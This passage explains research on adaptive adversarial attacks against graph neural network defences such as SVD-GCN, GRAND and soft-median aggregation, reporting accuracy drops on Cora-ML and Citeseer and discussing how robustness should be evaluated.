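Mujkanovic and colleagues took three days to develop an attack on SVD-GCN. This defence replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation built from its largest singular values, which filters out most ordinary edits. The researchers estimated how much of each new edge would survive the approximation and chose edits accordingly, many of them links to well-connected nodes. Changing 2 per cent of the edges in Cora-ML cut accuracy to below 24 per cent. Deleting edges was unusually effective against three other defences, so no single set of edits can test every model.

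Two defences kept some of their advantage in certain settings. GRAND trains on randomly altered features, and the other replaces the average over neighbours with a softened median. Across the models, higher clean accuracy went with higher robustness, so the study found no trade-off between the two. Adversarial and constrained training fit this finding, since they reduce clean accuracy only slightly or not at all.

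The researchers published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A model that fails on any of them is not robust, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. SVD-GCN, for example, would have passed part of the test if it had not included graphs altered specifically for it.

The study left out adversarial training, but Gosch and colleagues later met its standard by computing every attack, including those on the softened median, on the trained model itself. On Citeseer, the median defence kept 61.5 per cent accuracy under the 25 per cent LR-BCD attack, compared with 70.1 per cent for the adversarially trained GPR-GNN. Cerviño and colleagues tested only random perturbations, so an attacker might still find harmful edits within the same size limit. The 2026 benchmark used fixed surrogate models to compute its attacks, which makes its results for defended models less reliable.

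Even an attack on the model itself can miss the most damaging edits. With the same overall budget, PR-BCD is allowed to make every change that LR-BCD can make, and many more, so a perfect PR-BCD attack would do at least as much damage as LR-BCD. Yet on Citeseer, PR-BCD left an ordinary GAT with an average accuracy of 35.7 per cent, while LR-BCD left it with 29.4 per cent. The exact gap is uncertain because the test used only three random splits.
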